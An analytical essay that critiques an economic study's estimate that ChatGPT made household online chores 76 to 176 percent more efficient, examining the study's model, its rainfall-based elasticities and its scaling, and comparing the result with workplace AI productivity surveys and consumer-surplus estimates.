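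The results for Wikipedia depend on what the researchers measured. Blank and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that views fell more for articles that resembled ChatGPT's output. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in ChatGPT adopters' visits to Wikipedia, but their margin of error was wide enough to miss a large drop. They also found that visits to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about two thirds. That estimate is based on only 287 people and is barely significant, although other studies of the site also found declines.

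Some of the more recent losses have causes other than chatbots. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that Google's AI-written answers cut search traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 5 percent, compared with the same articles in German and French. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website.

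These studies broadly agree that people moved some of their questions from search engines to chatbots, but their results differ on the rest of people's browsing. Padilla and colleagues found almost no change in total page requests outside search, email, shopping and news, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 26 percent to a rise of 25 percent, and no measurable effect on visits to the major social media sites. For total time online, even the low end of the IV interval from Blank and colleagues is an increase of about 26 percent. The comparison is imperfect because page requests don't measure time, and because Blank and colleagues found most of their effects in 2024, a year after the data from Padilla and colleagues end. Still, a large shift toward leisure was not yet visible among people who took up chatbots in 2023.

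## How the figure of 76 to 176 percent was derived

The browsing records show how many hours households spent online, but not how many tasks they finished. To get from hours to efficiency, Blank and colleagues need to know how long a household would have spent on productive sites if ChatGPT had not made anything faster, which they estimate with an economic model. They had already set out much of the model in their November 2025 draft, and said in a note that they would add the calculations in a later version.

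### A model from research on video games

The original model comes from *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021). American men aged 21 to 30 increased their recreational computer time from 3.3 hours a week in 2004–07 to 6.1 hours in 2014–17, a rise of about 60 log points. They also had more free time overall, so they may have played more because games had improved or just because they had more hours to fill. Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much computer time young men normally add when they get more leisure. On that basis, they attributed 22 of the 60 log points to the extra leisure and the other 38 to better technology.

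Blank, Schubert and Zhang apply the same reasoning in reverse to chores. They take it as a sign of better technology when people spend less time on chores than expected.

In their version, a household has a fixed amount of time online and divides it between leisure and productive tasks. The benefit it gets from each activity is

(θ × ξ × hours)^(1 − 1/η) ÷ (1 − 1/η)

Here θ is how much the household cares about the activity, and ξ is its efficiency, meaning how much an hour produces. A higher η (eta) means that extra output loses its value more slowly. It is low for filling in forms, if the tenth completed form is worth far less than the first, and high for watching a series, if the tenth episode is nearly as good as the first.

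The household chooses the split that gives it the largest total benefit. At that point, the last hour of each activity must be worth the same, because otherwise it would pay to move an hour from one to the other. This condition leads to an equation for the time spent on each activity:

ln(hours) = (η − 1) × ln(θ × ξ) − η × ln(ω)

The symbol ω stands for the value of one more hour online. If efficiency doubles and ω doesn't change, the equation gives these results:

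| η | Change in time spent (%) | Change in output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −29 | +41 |
| 0.84 | −11 | +79 |
| 1 | 0 | +100 |
| 1.24 | +18 | +136 |

When η is below 1, people spend less time on an activity that becomes more efficient, and when it is above 1, they spend more. Blank and colleagues' preferred assumptions imply an η of 0.84 for productive tasks and 1.24 for leisure. If ChatGPT doubled the speed of chores, a household with an η of 0.84 would do 79 percent more of them and spend only 11 percent less time on them. The size of the efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on η.

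### Using rain to measure how people divide extra time

Nobody can observe η directly, but in the model it also determines how people divide extra time online. The Engel elasticity of time measures this response as the percentage change in time spent on one activity when total online time rises by 1 percent. In the model, it equals the activity's η divided by the average η across the household's online activities. Measuring the elasticities therefore gives the ratios between the values of η, but not the values themselves.

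A simple comparison of people who spend more and less time online could be misleading. Someone applying for jobs, for example, spends more time online because of a productive task, which would make productive time look more responsive to total time online than it is. Blank and colleagues wanted changes in online time that were unrelated to what people needed to get done, so they used rain, which keeps people indoors.

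Blank, Schubert and Zhang matched daily rainfall records to 206 of the 210 metropolitan areas in the browsing data. They then grouped households by age, income and area, and estimated how each group's browsing changed with rainfall in each quarter. The intervals below are calculated from their published t-statistics.

| Time on | Simple comparison | Using rainfall | Rough 95 percent interval, using rainfall |
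|---|---|---|---|
| Productive sites | 0.991 | 0.931 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Mixed-use sites | 1.026 | 1.110 | 0.99 to 1.23 |
| Leisure sites | 1.130 | 1.374 | 1.20 to 1.54 |

A household that spends 10 percent more time online therefore adds about 9 percent to its productive time and 14 percent to its leisure. Productive browsing is barely a time necessity, because it grows almost as fast as total time online. By this estimate, a person who spends twice as much time online would spend 91 percent more time on productive sites, which is more than Schubert's example of tax returns suggests.

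Rain is an imperfect source of extra time because it cancels hikes and ball games, which people may replace with online leisure in particular. That would make the estimated leisure elasticity too high. The published regressions also don't control for area, so they compare Seattle with Phoenix as well as wet quarters with dry ones, and people in rainy cities may have different habits.

Another concern is that the researchers apply the elasticities to a 4.5-fold increase in leisure, while a wet quarter presumably changes browsing only modestly. Nobody knows whether people would divide several times as many hours in the same proportions as a few extra ones.

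### From 151 log points to 176 percent

The calculation starts with the estimated effects of adopting ChatGPT, a rise of 151 log points in leisure time and 1.1 in productive time. The productive elasticity is 0.678 times the leisure one (0.931 ÷ 1.374). If leisure rose by 151 log points only because people had more time online, productive time should have risen by 0.678 × 151, or about 102 log points. It actually rose by 1.1, which leaves a gap of 101. As an equation:

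(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011 = 1.01

On the left, η is the value for productive tasks and δ is the efficiency gain. A δ of 1 would mean that an hour produces twice as much. Converting 1.01 from a logarithm gives 2.76, or an increase of 176 percent, which is the top of the published range.

For a household with six hours of online chores a week, the expected time after adopting ChatGPT would be 16.7 hours, while the estimated time is 6.1 hours. The expected time is 2.76 times the estimated time, or 176 percent higher.

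The value of an extra hour online, ω, cancels out of this calculation, so the researchers need only their estimates for leisure and productive time. This is an advantage because their estimate that total online time rose 3.5-fold is hard to reconcile with their other results.

But those estimates are very uncertain. Even if every other number were exactly right, the 95 percent interval for leisure would put the result anywhere from 6 to about 615 percent. Aguiar and colleagues repeated their whole calculation on resampled data and reported a standard error of 14.8 for their estimate of 38.3 log points. Blank and colleagues give no standard error for the efficiency gain. Their range of 76 to 176 percent comes from varying an assumption about leisure, so it isn't a margin of error.

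The result also depends on the choice of elasticities, and the researchers cautiously used the ones that give the lowest of four figures. With the elasticities from the simple comparison, the same calculation gives 272 percent. They also estimated elasticities from shares of browsing time, following Aguiar and colleagues more closely, which give about 219 percent with rainfall and 285 percent without it.

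### Allowing for better leisure

So far, the calculation assumes that ChatGPT did not improve leisure. If it also made online leisure better, people would spend more time on online leisure, because leisure is assumed to have an η above 1. Faster chores would then explain only part of the increase in leisure, and the estimated gain for chores would be smaller.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang assume that the gain in leisure is some fraction of the gain in productive tasks. To choose a plausible fraction, they compare the share of activities that ChatGPT could help with on leisure sites (17.7 percent) and on productive sites (50.7 percent). However, they mistakenly divide 0.117 instead of 0.177 by 0.507, which gives 0.23 rather than 0.35.

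The researchers treat 0.5, about double the mistaken ratio, as the highest plausible fraction. The error makes little difference, because doubling the correct ratio would give 0.7, which lowers the bottom of the published range only from 76 to 71 percent. A bigger weakness is that the ratio is based on the number of activities ChatGPT could help with, not on how much it would help.

Once leisure can improve too, the result depends on the average η, which the rainfall estimates can't supply. Blank and colleagues consider values between 0.73 and 1.07. Below that range, leisure would no longer have an η above 1, and above it, productive tasks would no longer have one below 1. They use the midpoint, 0.9, and call it "a pragmatic choice". This is their table of scaled efficiency gains, rounded to whole percentages:

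| Average η | No leisure gain | Leisure gain ¼ as large | Leisure gain ½ as large | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| 0.90 | 176 | 85 | 76 | 66 |
| 1.00 | 176 | 34 | 29 | 24 |
| 1.07 | 176 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The headline range of 76 to 176 percent comes from the second row, excluding the last column. If the researchers had used an average η of 1, which they call a "salient benchmark", the range would have been 29 to 176 percent. The whole table runs from 1 to 176 percent.

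Schubert writes that the assumptions can be debated but "almost always imply very large efficiency gains". This is right even though most of the figures in the table's bottom row are 1 or 2 percent, because none of the numbers in the table is a plain gain in efficiency.

### What happens without the scaling

The plain gain, 1 + δ, is how many times as much a household gets done per hour. The published figures are based on its logarithm multiplied by 1 − η, where η is the value for productive tasks. With the preferred average of 0.9, that η is 0.931 × 0.9, or 0.838, so the multiplier is 0.162. The plain gain can be recovered by dividing that product by 0.162 and then taking the exponential.

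At the high end, 1.01 divided by 0.162 is 6.25, which converts from logarithms to a multiple of about 519. At the low end, the scaled gain of 76 percent is 0.563 in logarithms, and dividing by 0.162 gives 3.47, or a multiple of 32. So with the researchers' own preferred assumptions, households became 32 to 519 times as efficient at productive tasks.

The reason is the small time saving in the earlier table. If each doubling of efficiency cuts the time people spend on chores by only 11 percent, it takes about nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase in efficiency, to bring 16.7 hours down to 6.1.

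The plain multiples come from solving the paper's equation with the published inputs for every combination of assumptions. They do not appear in the paper.

| Average η | No leisure gain | Leisure gain ¼ as large | Leisure gain ½ as large | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 519 | 45 | 32 | 23 |
| 1.00 | 2.4 million | 67 | 39 | 23 |
| 1.07 | A number with 115 digits | 88 | 45 | 23 |

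The smallest multiple in the table is 23. In the last column, the scaled gain falls from 174 percent to 1 percent, even though the plain gain is the same in every row.

Multiples this large are not believable as averages for everything people do on productive sites. At 32 times the efficiency, a one-hour task would take less than two minutes, and at 519 times, about seven seconds. Even at the low end, a household that still spent about six hours a week on online chores would complete what used to take 195 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

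The low end also requires a very large improvement in leisure. If the leisure gain is half as large as the productive one, leisure sites must have become nearly 17 times as good per hour. But Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT has no obvious use in gaming.

### Why scaling caused less trouble in the original study

Aguiar and colleagues also estimated a scaled gain. Their estimate for computer leisure, 38 log points or about 2.9 percent a year, is the change in technology multiplied by η − 1. They wrote the multiplier beside the number and explained that time use alone can't determine the unscaled gain.

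Blank, Schubert and Zhang used the falling prices of computers and video games, along with spending and the value of people's time, to calculate that the technology had improved by 3.6 percent a year. Compared with the scaled 2.9 percent, this rate implies an η of 1.81 for computer leisure and an average η of about 0.73 for leisure activities. They called the calculation "a rough guide rather than a firm estimate".

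For computer games, the multiplier was about 0.81, so the scaled and plain gains were similar. Games were a strong luxury, with an η well above 1. Productive browsing has an η close to 1, which means people hardly change the time they spend on a task when it gets faster. The multiplier is then small, and the two gains differ greatly. Aguiar and colleagues also didn't need the plain gain for their main question, how better games affected working hours, because the multiplier cancels out under their baseline assumptions.

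Blank and colleagues use the word "scaled" when they present their table but omit it from the introduction, where they write that ChatGPT approximately doubles the efficiency of productive tasks. They also compare the range with results from workplace experiments, which measure unscaled gains. The press coverage followed the introduction's wording.

At the high end, "76 to 176 percent more efficient" means that adopters spent about 64 percent less time on productive sites than the model predicts from the rise in their leisure. The low end is harder to put into words because it also depends on how much leisure improved. The range therefore can't mean that a one-hour chore now takes between 22 and 34 minutes.

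If η for productive tasks were zero, a household would do a fixed list of chores and then stop, which is probably how most readers picture the saving. The scaled and plain gains would then be the same. But the household wouldn't add chores when it had more time online, so the expected increase of 102 log points would disappear, along with the gap from which the researchers calculate the gain.

### Where the extra hours came from

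In the simple version of the model, total online time is fixed, so leisure can grow only by replacing productive or mixed-use time. For a household that divides 100 hours in the same proportions as the panel did in 2021, with an average η of 0.9, making productive tasks 519 times as efficient would raise leisure by 68 percent and cut productive time by almost half. In the low-end case, leisure would roughly double. Neither result resembles the estimates, in which leisure rises 4.5-fold and productive time stays flat.

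The simple version suits the November draft better, because Blank and colleagues said in that draft that the model predicted little or no rise in total browsing. In March, when the estimated rise was large, they let total time vary in the efficiency calculation. The equation still works, but the model doesn't explain why households would spend so much more time online.

If anything, the model predicts that a household able to move time freely between the computer and the rest of its life would spend less time at the computer. When chores go faster and η is below 1, the household runs out of valuable things to do, so an extra hour online is worth less. With the value per hour unchanged, its 100 hours would fall to about 65 at the high end of the range and 94 at the low end.

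For leisure to rise 4.5-fold, the value of an extra hour online would have to fall by about half in the low-end case and by 71 percent in the high-end case. People would keep adding these less valuable hours only if their time away from the computer had also lost much of its value, and it isn't clear why ChatGPT would cause that.

Some of the leisure may simply have moved to the computer from phones or televisions. The calculation would still predict more productive time to match the extra leisure, and would count any shortfall as a gain in efficiency.

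Changes in taste cause the same problem. In the model's equations, θ and ξ always appear multiplied together, so the researchers can't tell a change in what people like from a change in how efficient they are. If leisure rose because children in the more exposed households had grown older, the calculation would attribute the increase to faster chores.

### Comparing with mixed-use sites instead

To work out how much productive time should have changed, the researchers need another activity for comparison, ideally one that ChatGPT didn't affect, and they use leisure. The appendix to the March paper allows mixed-use sites as an alternative, and the published estimates are enough to try it.

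Adopters' time on mixed-use sites fell by 28.5 log points. Given the elasticities, productive time should have fallen by about 24 log points, but it rose by 1.1. By the paper's formula, this extra time amounts to a scaled efficiency loss of about 22 percent.

The comparison would be valid even if ChatGPT also changed what people do on mixed-use sites. With the preferred average of 0.9, the η for those sites is 0.999, and at that value people spend the same amount of time on an activity however efficient it becomes.

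The estimate for mixed-use sites is too imprecise to show that ChatGPT slowed people down, and it is compatible with a true increase in time on those sites. But the result is not solid, because it changes from a large gain to a loss when the comparison changes. Blank and colleagues write that they consider the effect of mixed-use sites in the calibration, but their published results all use leisure. Aguiar and colleagues did run a check of this kind. Their estimate rose from 38 to 60 when they compared computer leisure with all other leisure instead of with eating, sleeping and personal care.

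### Whether faster chores take less time

The argument also depends on η being below 1 for productive tasks. Otherwise, people would spend the same time or more on chores that became faster, and flat productive time would no longer be a sign of efficiency.

The rainfall estimates show that η is lower for productive tasks than for the average online activity. This makes productive time a necessity in the sense that its share of total online time falls as the total grows. The estimates don't establish that η for productive tasks is below 1, because that also depends on the average η. The paper uses "necessity" for both properties, which makes them easy to confuse.

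Blank and colleagues infer the second property from their own results. Total browsing rose after adoption but productive browsing did not, so they conclude that η must be below 1. This inference assumes that ChatGPT made productive tasks more efficient, and the size of that gain is what they are trying to estimate. If productive time stayed flat for another reason, the result is not evidence about η.

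The other support for a low value is the 0.73 from Aguiar and colleagues, but that is an average over activities such as sleeping, watching television and socializing, estimated for men in their twenties. The average for online activities could well be different. Aguiar and colleagues also used 1.19 for their main results and 0.73 only as an alternative. An average of 1.19 would put η for productive tasks at 1.11. If leisure sites gained nothing, the same browsing estimates would then imply that ChatGPT made people less efficient. Blank and colleagues mention 1.19 but stop their table at 1.07.

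### The case for a large gain

The best argument for the researchers' conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Productive time normally grows almost in step with total time online. But among households that adopted ChatGPT because of their earlier browsing, the productive share of time online fell by an estimated 21.5 percentage points, one of the study's more precise results. People also tended to use ChatGPT around productive sites. A tool that speeds up productive tasks would explain both findings, and ChatGPT almost certainly saved some people time.

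Blank, Schubert and Zhang also give three reasons to expect larger gains at home than at work. People are often beginners at the tasks they do at home, and beginners tend to gain most from AI. The estimates come from the households whose browsing overlapped most with what ChatGPT can do. And many home tasks involve reading several websites, which a single question to a chatbot can replace. The researchers estimate gains of 500 percent to well over 1,000 percent for tasks such as comparing products or understanding a symptom, and argue that an average of 76 to 176 percent is reasonable once tasks with smaller gains are included.

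That would be a good defense if 76 to 176 percent were the plain gain, but the smallest plain multiple their model produces is 23. In their example of the leaking tap, a two-minute chat replaces half an hour of reading, which is only 15 times as fast. The 23 is meant to be an average that includes shopping on Amazon and reading course websites.

A gain that large would also make it surprising that so few people had tried ChatGPT. In the model, a household adopts it when the time it would save exceeds the time it takes to learn. At 32 times the efficiency, a household with one hour of online chores a week could finish them in two minutes and would recover an evening spent learning the tool within about a month. Yet 84 percent of households in the main sample had not opened ChatGPT on their home computer by the end of 2024.

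## How gains at home compare with gains at work

Blank, Schubert and Zhang write that their figure of 76 to 176 percent is larger than the results of workplace experiments, and that benefits at home are likely to be "a substantial share" of AI's overall economic impact. USC Marshall goes further than the paper by claiming that generative AI now brings its largest productivity gains at home. Schubert suggests the benefits at home could matter as much as the effects on jobs, or more, but only if other researchers get estimates "in the same ballpark".

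The gain on a typical task and the total across the country need separate answers.

### What the workplace studies measured

Blank and colleagues compare their result with four studies from 2023. Noy and Zhang gave people ChatGPT for professional writing tasks, and Peng and colleagues gave programmers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants who used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. All three teams measured how long the work took.

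Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond instead counted how many customer problems support agents solved per hour. A chart from their study in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows that agents who got an AI assistant in their fifth month on the job were solving about 3.2 problems an hour by their tenth, compared with about 2.6 for agents who never had it.

These results are in different units. A worker who needs 40 percent less time gets 67 percent more done in an hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. The fourth column below converts all four results to output per hour, reading "faster" as "in less time". The last column converts them to the scale of the household study, whose published percentages are derived from the gain in output per hour but are smaller. This second conversion uses the paper's formula and preferred assumptions but is not in the paper.

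| Study | Work | Published result | Extra output per hour (%) | On the household study's scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | 40% less time | 67 | 9 |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer support, novices | 34% more productive | 34 | 5 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting | 25.1% faster | 34 | 5 |
| Peng and colleagues | Programming | 55.8% faster | 126 | 14 |

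If the 76 to 176 percent gain at home were an ordinary gain in output per hour, the programming result would fall in the middle of that range, and gains at home would not clearly be larger than gains at work. On the household study's own scale, the workplace gains are only 5 to 14 percent, far below the gain at home. It is more likely that the model overstates the gain at home than that people planning holidays benefit so much more than programmers.

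The experiments also measured performance on the tasks directly, whereas Blank and colleagues had to infer the gain from browsing time.

### Why people might gain more at home

In the workplace studies, less productive workers tended to gain the most from generative AI. This supports the researchers' argument that people gain more at home because they are mostly beginners there. Few people are trained in both plumbing and tax law, so most households have many tasks they do badly. However, beginners are also less likely to notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong.

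The paper uses a leaking tap to illustrate its argument that one chat can replace visits to many websites. In the example, about 25 minutes of searching falls to two, though nobody measured these times. The paper calls this "a time savings exceeding 1,000%", but the percentage describes an increase in speed, since nobody can save more than 100 percent of the time a task takes.

The example also leaves out the repair time. If fixing the tap takes an hour, the whole job goes from about 85 minutes to 62, a 37 percent gain in output per hour, which is close to the result for support agents. The gain is much larger for tasks that only involve looking something up, such as finding out whether a symptom needs a doctor.

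The researchers focused on the most exposed households, which may explain why their estimate is high but doesn't suggest that homes gain more than workplaces. It would be fairer to compare these households with workers whose jobs overlap most with what AI can do. Those workers probably include programmers, who had the largest gain of the four groups.

### How much time workers save

Workplace experiments cover tasks that researchers chose because AI could help with them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate how much time AI saves in an ordinary week. They asked American workers who had used it how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The time saved rose from 1.41 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

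The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and that it assisted with 6.3 percent of all work hours. The same answers give three very different estimates of the gain, depending on which hours you divide by.

| Time saved as a share of | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent working with AI | 2.17 ÷ 6.3 | 34 |
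| All work hours of people who used AI | 2.17 ÷ 39.2 | 5.5 |
| All work hours of all workers | – | 2.2 |

The middle row assumes that AI users work about as many hours as other people. The top row is closest to what an experiment measures, and its gain is about the same as those for consultants and support agents. Slashdot's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* quotes an earlier version of the research, in which the gain was 33 percent for each hour of use.

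The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives similar results from a separate survey in March 2026. About 55 percent of workers had used AI for their job, and 70 percent of those, or 38.5 percent of all workers, had done so in the past week. Of the people who had used it that week, 25 percent said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours, and 15 percent more than four hours. Another 10 percent said it saved no time, and 3 percent said it made their work take longer. If those who saved more than four hours saved six hours each, the average saving was about two hours.

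Time savings vary widely around the average. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample, and people who join such panels may use AI more than others do.

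OpenAI's own survey gives a higher figure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025), 9,000 workers at 100 companies said that its products saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or about 3.3 to 5 hours over a five-day week. Companies that take part in a survey by their AI supplier are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

All of these figures depend on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workers' answers with official Danish records of their pay and hours. Their latest survey covered 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development and customer support. By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users,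 and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

The workers may still have saved time, as they reported. Someone who finishes a report early and starts another works the same hours, and their pay rises only if the employer passes on some of the gain. The savings were also small, averaging 3 percent in an earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025).

In a survey of company executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reported in *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

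### From one task to everyone's week

The total time AI saves depends on how many people use it, how many hours they spend on tasks it helps with, and how much of that time it saves. The table applies this to 100 Americans of working age. The figures for work come from the spring 2026 surveys and assume 75 of the 100 people have jobs and work 40 hours a week. For home use, the number of users comes from Bick and colleagues, but the hours and savings are invented.

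| | People using AI | Weekly hours each would need without AI | Time saved (%) | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 29 | 8.6 | 26 | 65 |
| At home, only quick questions | 55 | 1 | 90 | 49 |
| At home, half of six hours of chores | 55 | 3 | 50 | 82 |

In the second row, AI makes tasks ten times as fast, but the 55 people together save less time than the 29 who use it at work. In the third row, the speed only doubles, but the total is larger because AI helps with more of the week. (The 26 percent for work is the same gain as the 34 percent above. A task that takes an hour with AI would have taken about an hour and 20 minutes without it, so AI saves about a quarter of the original time.)

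For home use to save more time in total than work use, the average private user would have to save more than about 70 minutes a week. Nobody seems to have measured this. In late 2024, adopting households spent roughly 15 minutes of every ten hours of browsing on ChatGPT. If they were online for ten hours a week, each minute with ChatGPT would have to save almost five minutes of other work. That is plausible for looking up a repair, but it is far above the rate workers report, which is 20 minutes saved for each hour they use AI. Phone use and heavier use since 2024 would raise the total for the home. However, the 55 people include anyone who uses AI outside work, even if they hadn't done so that week, which would lower the average.

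USC Marshall's claim is therefore unproven for total hours. For individual tasks, it depends on a model that gives implausibly large gains, although AI probably speeds up some lookups at home more than it speeds up most office work.

### Putting a dollar value on AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American AI users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025.

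At $124.50 a month per user, about 115 million users receive an annual consumer surplus of $172 billion, up from $116 billion. Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks these estimates, gives a figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The total has risen since March because the number of users grew, although the value per user fell slightly.

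A minority of users account for most of this value. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 in March 2026. If everyone had valued it at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, the average of $124.50 equals about six hours a month, while $11 equals about half an hour.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the last month of the browsing data, and found that the median amount people wanted for giving up ChatGPT was $0.52. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT had made a typical user's chores many times faster by then, because people who were saving even an hour a month would presumably have wanted more.

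The survey doesn't isolate the value of AI at home, because the offer covered all use and almost half the people in the March survey also used AI for work. The answers were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. The total may still be too low, since 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500 and the calculation doesn't count value above that amount.

GDP-B adds the benefits of free and new goods to the usual growth figures. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues valued these goods with experiments in which participants' choices could have real consequences. They found that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of economic welfare, and counting improvements in smartphones about 0.63. They haven't published a matching figure for generative AI. As a rough guide, the $56 billion rise in generative AI's consumer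 surplus between July 2025 and March 2026 is about 0.2 percent of a US GDP of around $30 trillion.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, estimates the value of all unpaid household work. According to BEA's *Research Spotlight*, this work made up 16 percent of an extended version of GDP in 2024 and 30 percent of extended consumer spending. Most of it is work a chatbot can't do, such as cooking, cleaning and childcare, so these shares are not an estimate of what AI could add.

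Household production accounts could even record a gain from AI as a loss. Statisticians generally value unpaid work by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the cost of hiring someone to do it. If a chatbot cuts the time a household spends on its tax return from four hours to two, the same completed return counts for half as much. Bridgman's *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* describes new BEA measures that make unpaid services easier to compare with paid ones. But to detect that chores are getting faster, statisticians would also need to count what households get done.

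### What happens to the time people save

Blank and colleagues argue that people spend the time they save at home on leisure. Time saved at work mostly goes to more work. Of the Danish chatbot users who saved time, 85 percent told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent it on other job tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. About 30 percent spent more time on the task that AI had sped up.

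AI may even lengthen the working day. Blank and colleagues cite *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues found that people in jobs more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours and may have less leisure as a result. One possible reason is that each hour of work produces more, so the worker and the employer have more to gain from adding another. When people use AI for chores at home, they can stop once the chores are done.

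The survey by Lazer and colleagues suggests that employers' expectations play a part. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. AI may not have caused the pressure, because demanding employers may also be the ones who push their staff to use AI.

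The Danish records don't show longer hours, but Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, while Jiang and colleagues compared people by how exposed their jobs were to AI. Payroll records can also miss unpaid work in the evening. If AI does lengthen the working day for some people, they could have less leisure overall even if chatbots speed up their chores.

### From ChatGPT in 2024 to the tools of late 2026

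Chatbots have become much more capable since the browsing data ended, and many can now carry out tasks with several steps as well as answer questions. The gains may have grown in proportion.

Workers' own reports show about the same time saving per user in late 2024 and spring 2026. In late 2024, 27 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026). Those users saved 5.4 percent of their hours, according to the same economists' *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). By spring 2026, 39 percent of workers were using it, but the saving per user was still about 5.5 percent. Almost all the growth in total time saved came from the increase in users.

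Time saved per user may have stayed flat because newer users had less to gain, which would hide larger savings among early users. Large improvements could also go unrecorded because the survey's top answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose saving rose from five hours a week to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

The median payment users would accept to give up AI for a month rose from $0.52 in December 2024 to about $11 in March 2026. The early survey was small, but the increase is large enough to suggest that AI became much more useful to ordinary users after the browsing data ended. If so, results from 2024 could understate what households gain today, even though the published efficiency figure is probably too high for the period it covers.

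The balance between gains at home and gains at work could also change. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that workers used AI for a wide range of tasks, but that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. If the rest start, total savings at work could grow a lot even if the technology doesn't improve.

The direction of the household result may hold for later users better than its size does. People still have reason to use a chatbot when it saves them a long search, and nobody at home can assign them more work when they finish early. But the estimates describe households that adopted ChatGPT early because it suited what they already did online. People who started in 2026 may use it for other things and save less time.

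Repeating the study with current data would also be difficult because tracking software could mistake a chatbot's activity for the household's. When a chatbot opens websites in the user's own browser to compare flights or fill in a form, the software could record those visits as the household's browsing. The records might then include an hour of productive activity when the person was away from the computer.

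## Why older and poorer households used it less, and what they stand to gain

In their November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues tried to explain the gaps in adoption by each group's exposure and how strongly the group responded to it. Together these factors accounted for 2 to 8 percent of the income gap in ever having used ChatGPT and 3 to 13 percent of the age gap, so most of both gaps came from something else.

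### What past browsing explains

Blank, Schubert and Zhang used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups into parts. In mid-2024, the share of young households that had tried ChatGPT was 6.79 percentage points higher than the share of old ones. Average exposure was 12.3 percent for young households and 10.4 percent for old ones.

Young households also responded about twice as strongly to exposure as old ones. Going from zero to 100 percent exposure raised the chance of having tried ChatGPT by 11.28 percentage points in young households, 5.65 in old households and 7.72 across all households.

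The difference in exposure accounts for 0.15 points of the gap (0.019 × 7.72), and the difference in response for 0.59 points (0.104 × 5.63). Another 0.11 points (0.019 × 5.63) come from young households having both more exposure and a stronger response. The share of the gap explained is therefore:

(0.15 + 0.59 + 0.11) ÷ 6.79 = 12.5 percent

The table gives the published results, which use unrounded figures.

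| | Gap (points) | From exposure | From response | From both together | Explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High income against low income** | | | | | |
| Q4 2023 | 4.54 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 7.7 |
| Q2 2024 | 5.46 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.9 |
| **Young against old** | | | | | |
| Q4 2023 | 5.98 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Q2 2024 | 6.79 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 12.6 |
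| Q4 2024 | 10.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3.4 |

Even these small shares may be too high for income. The decomposition includes a small estimated difference in how income groups responded to exposure, although that difference was not statistically significant. Without it, the explained share of the income gap in mid-2024 falls from 5.5 to about 1.5 percent.

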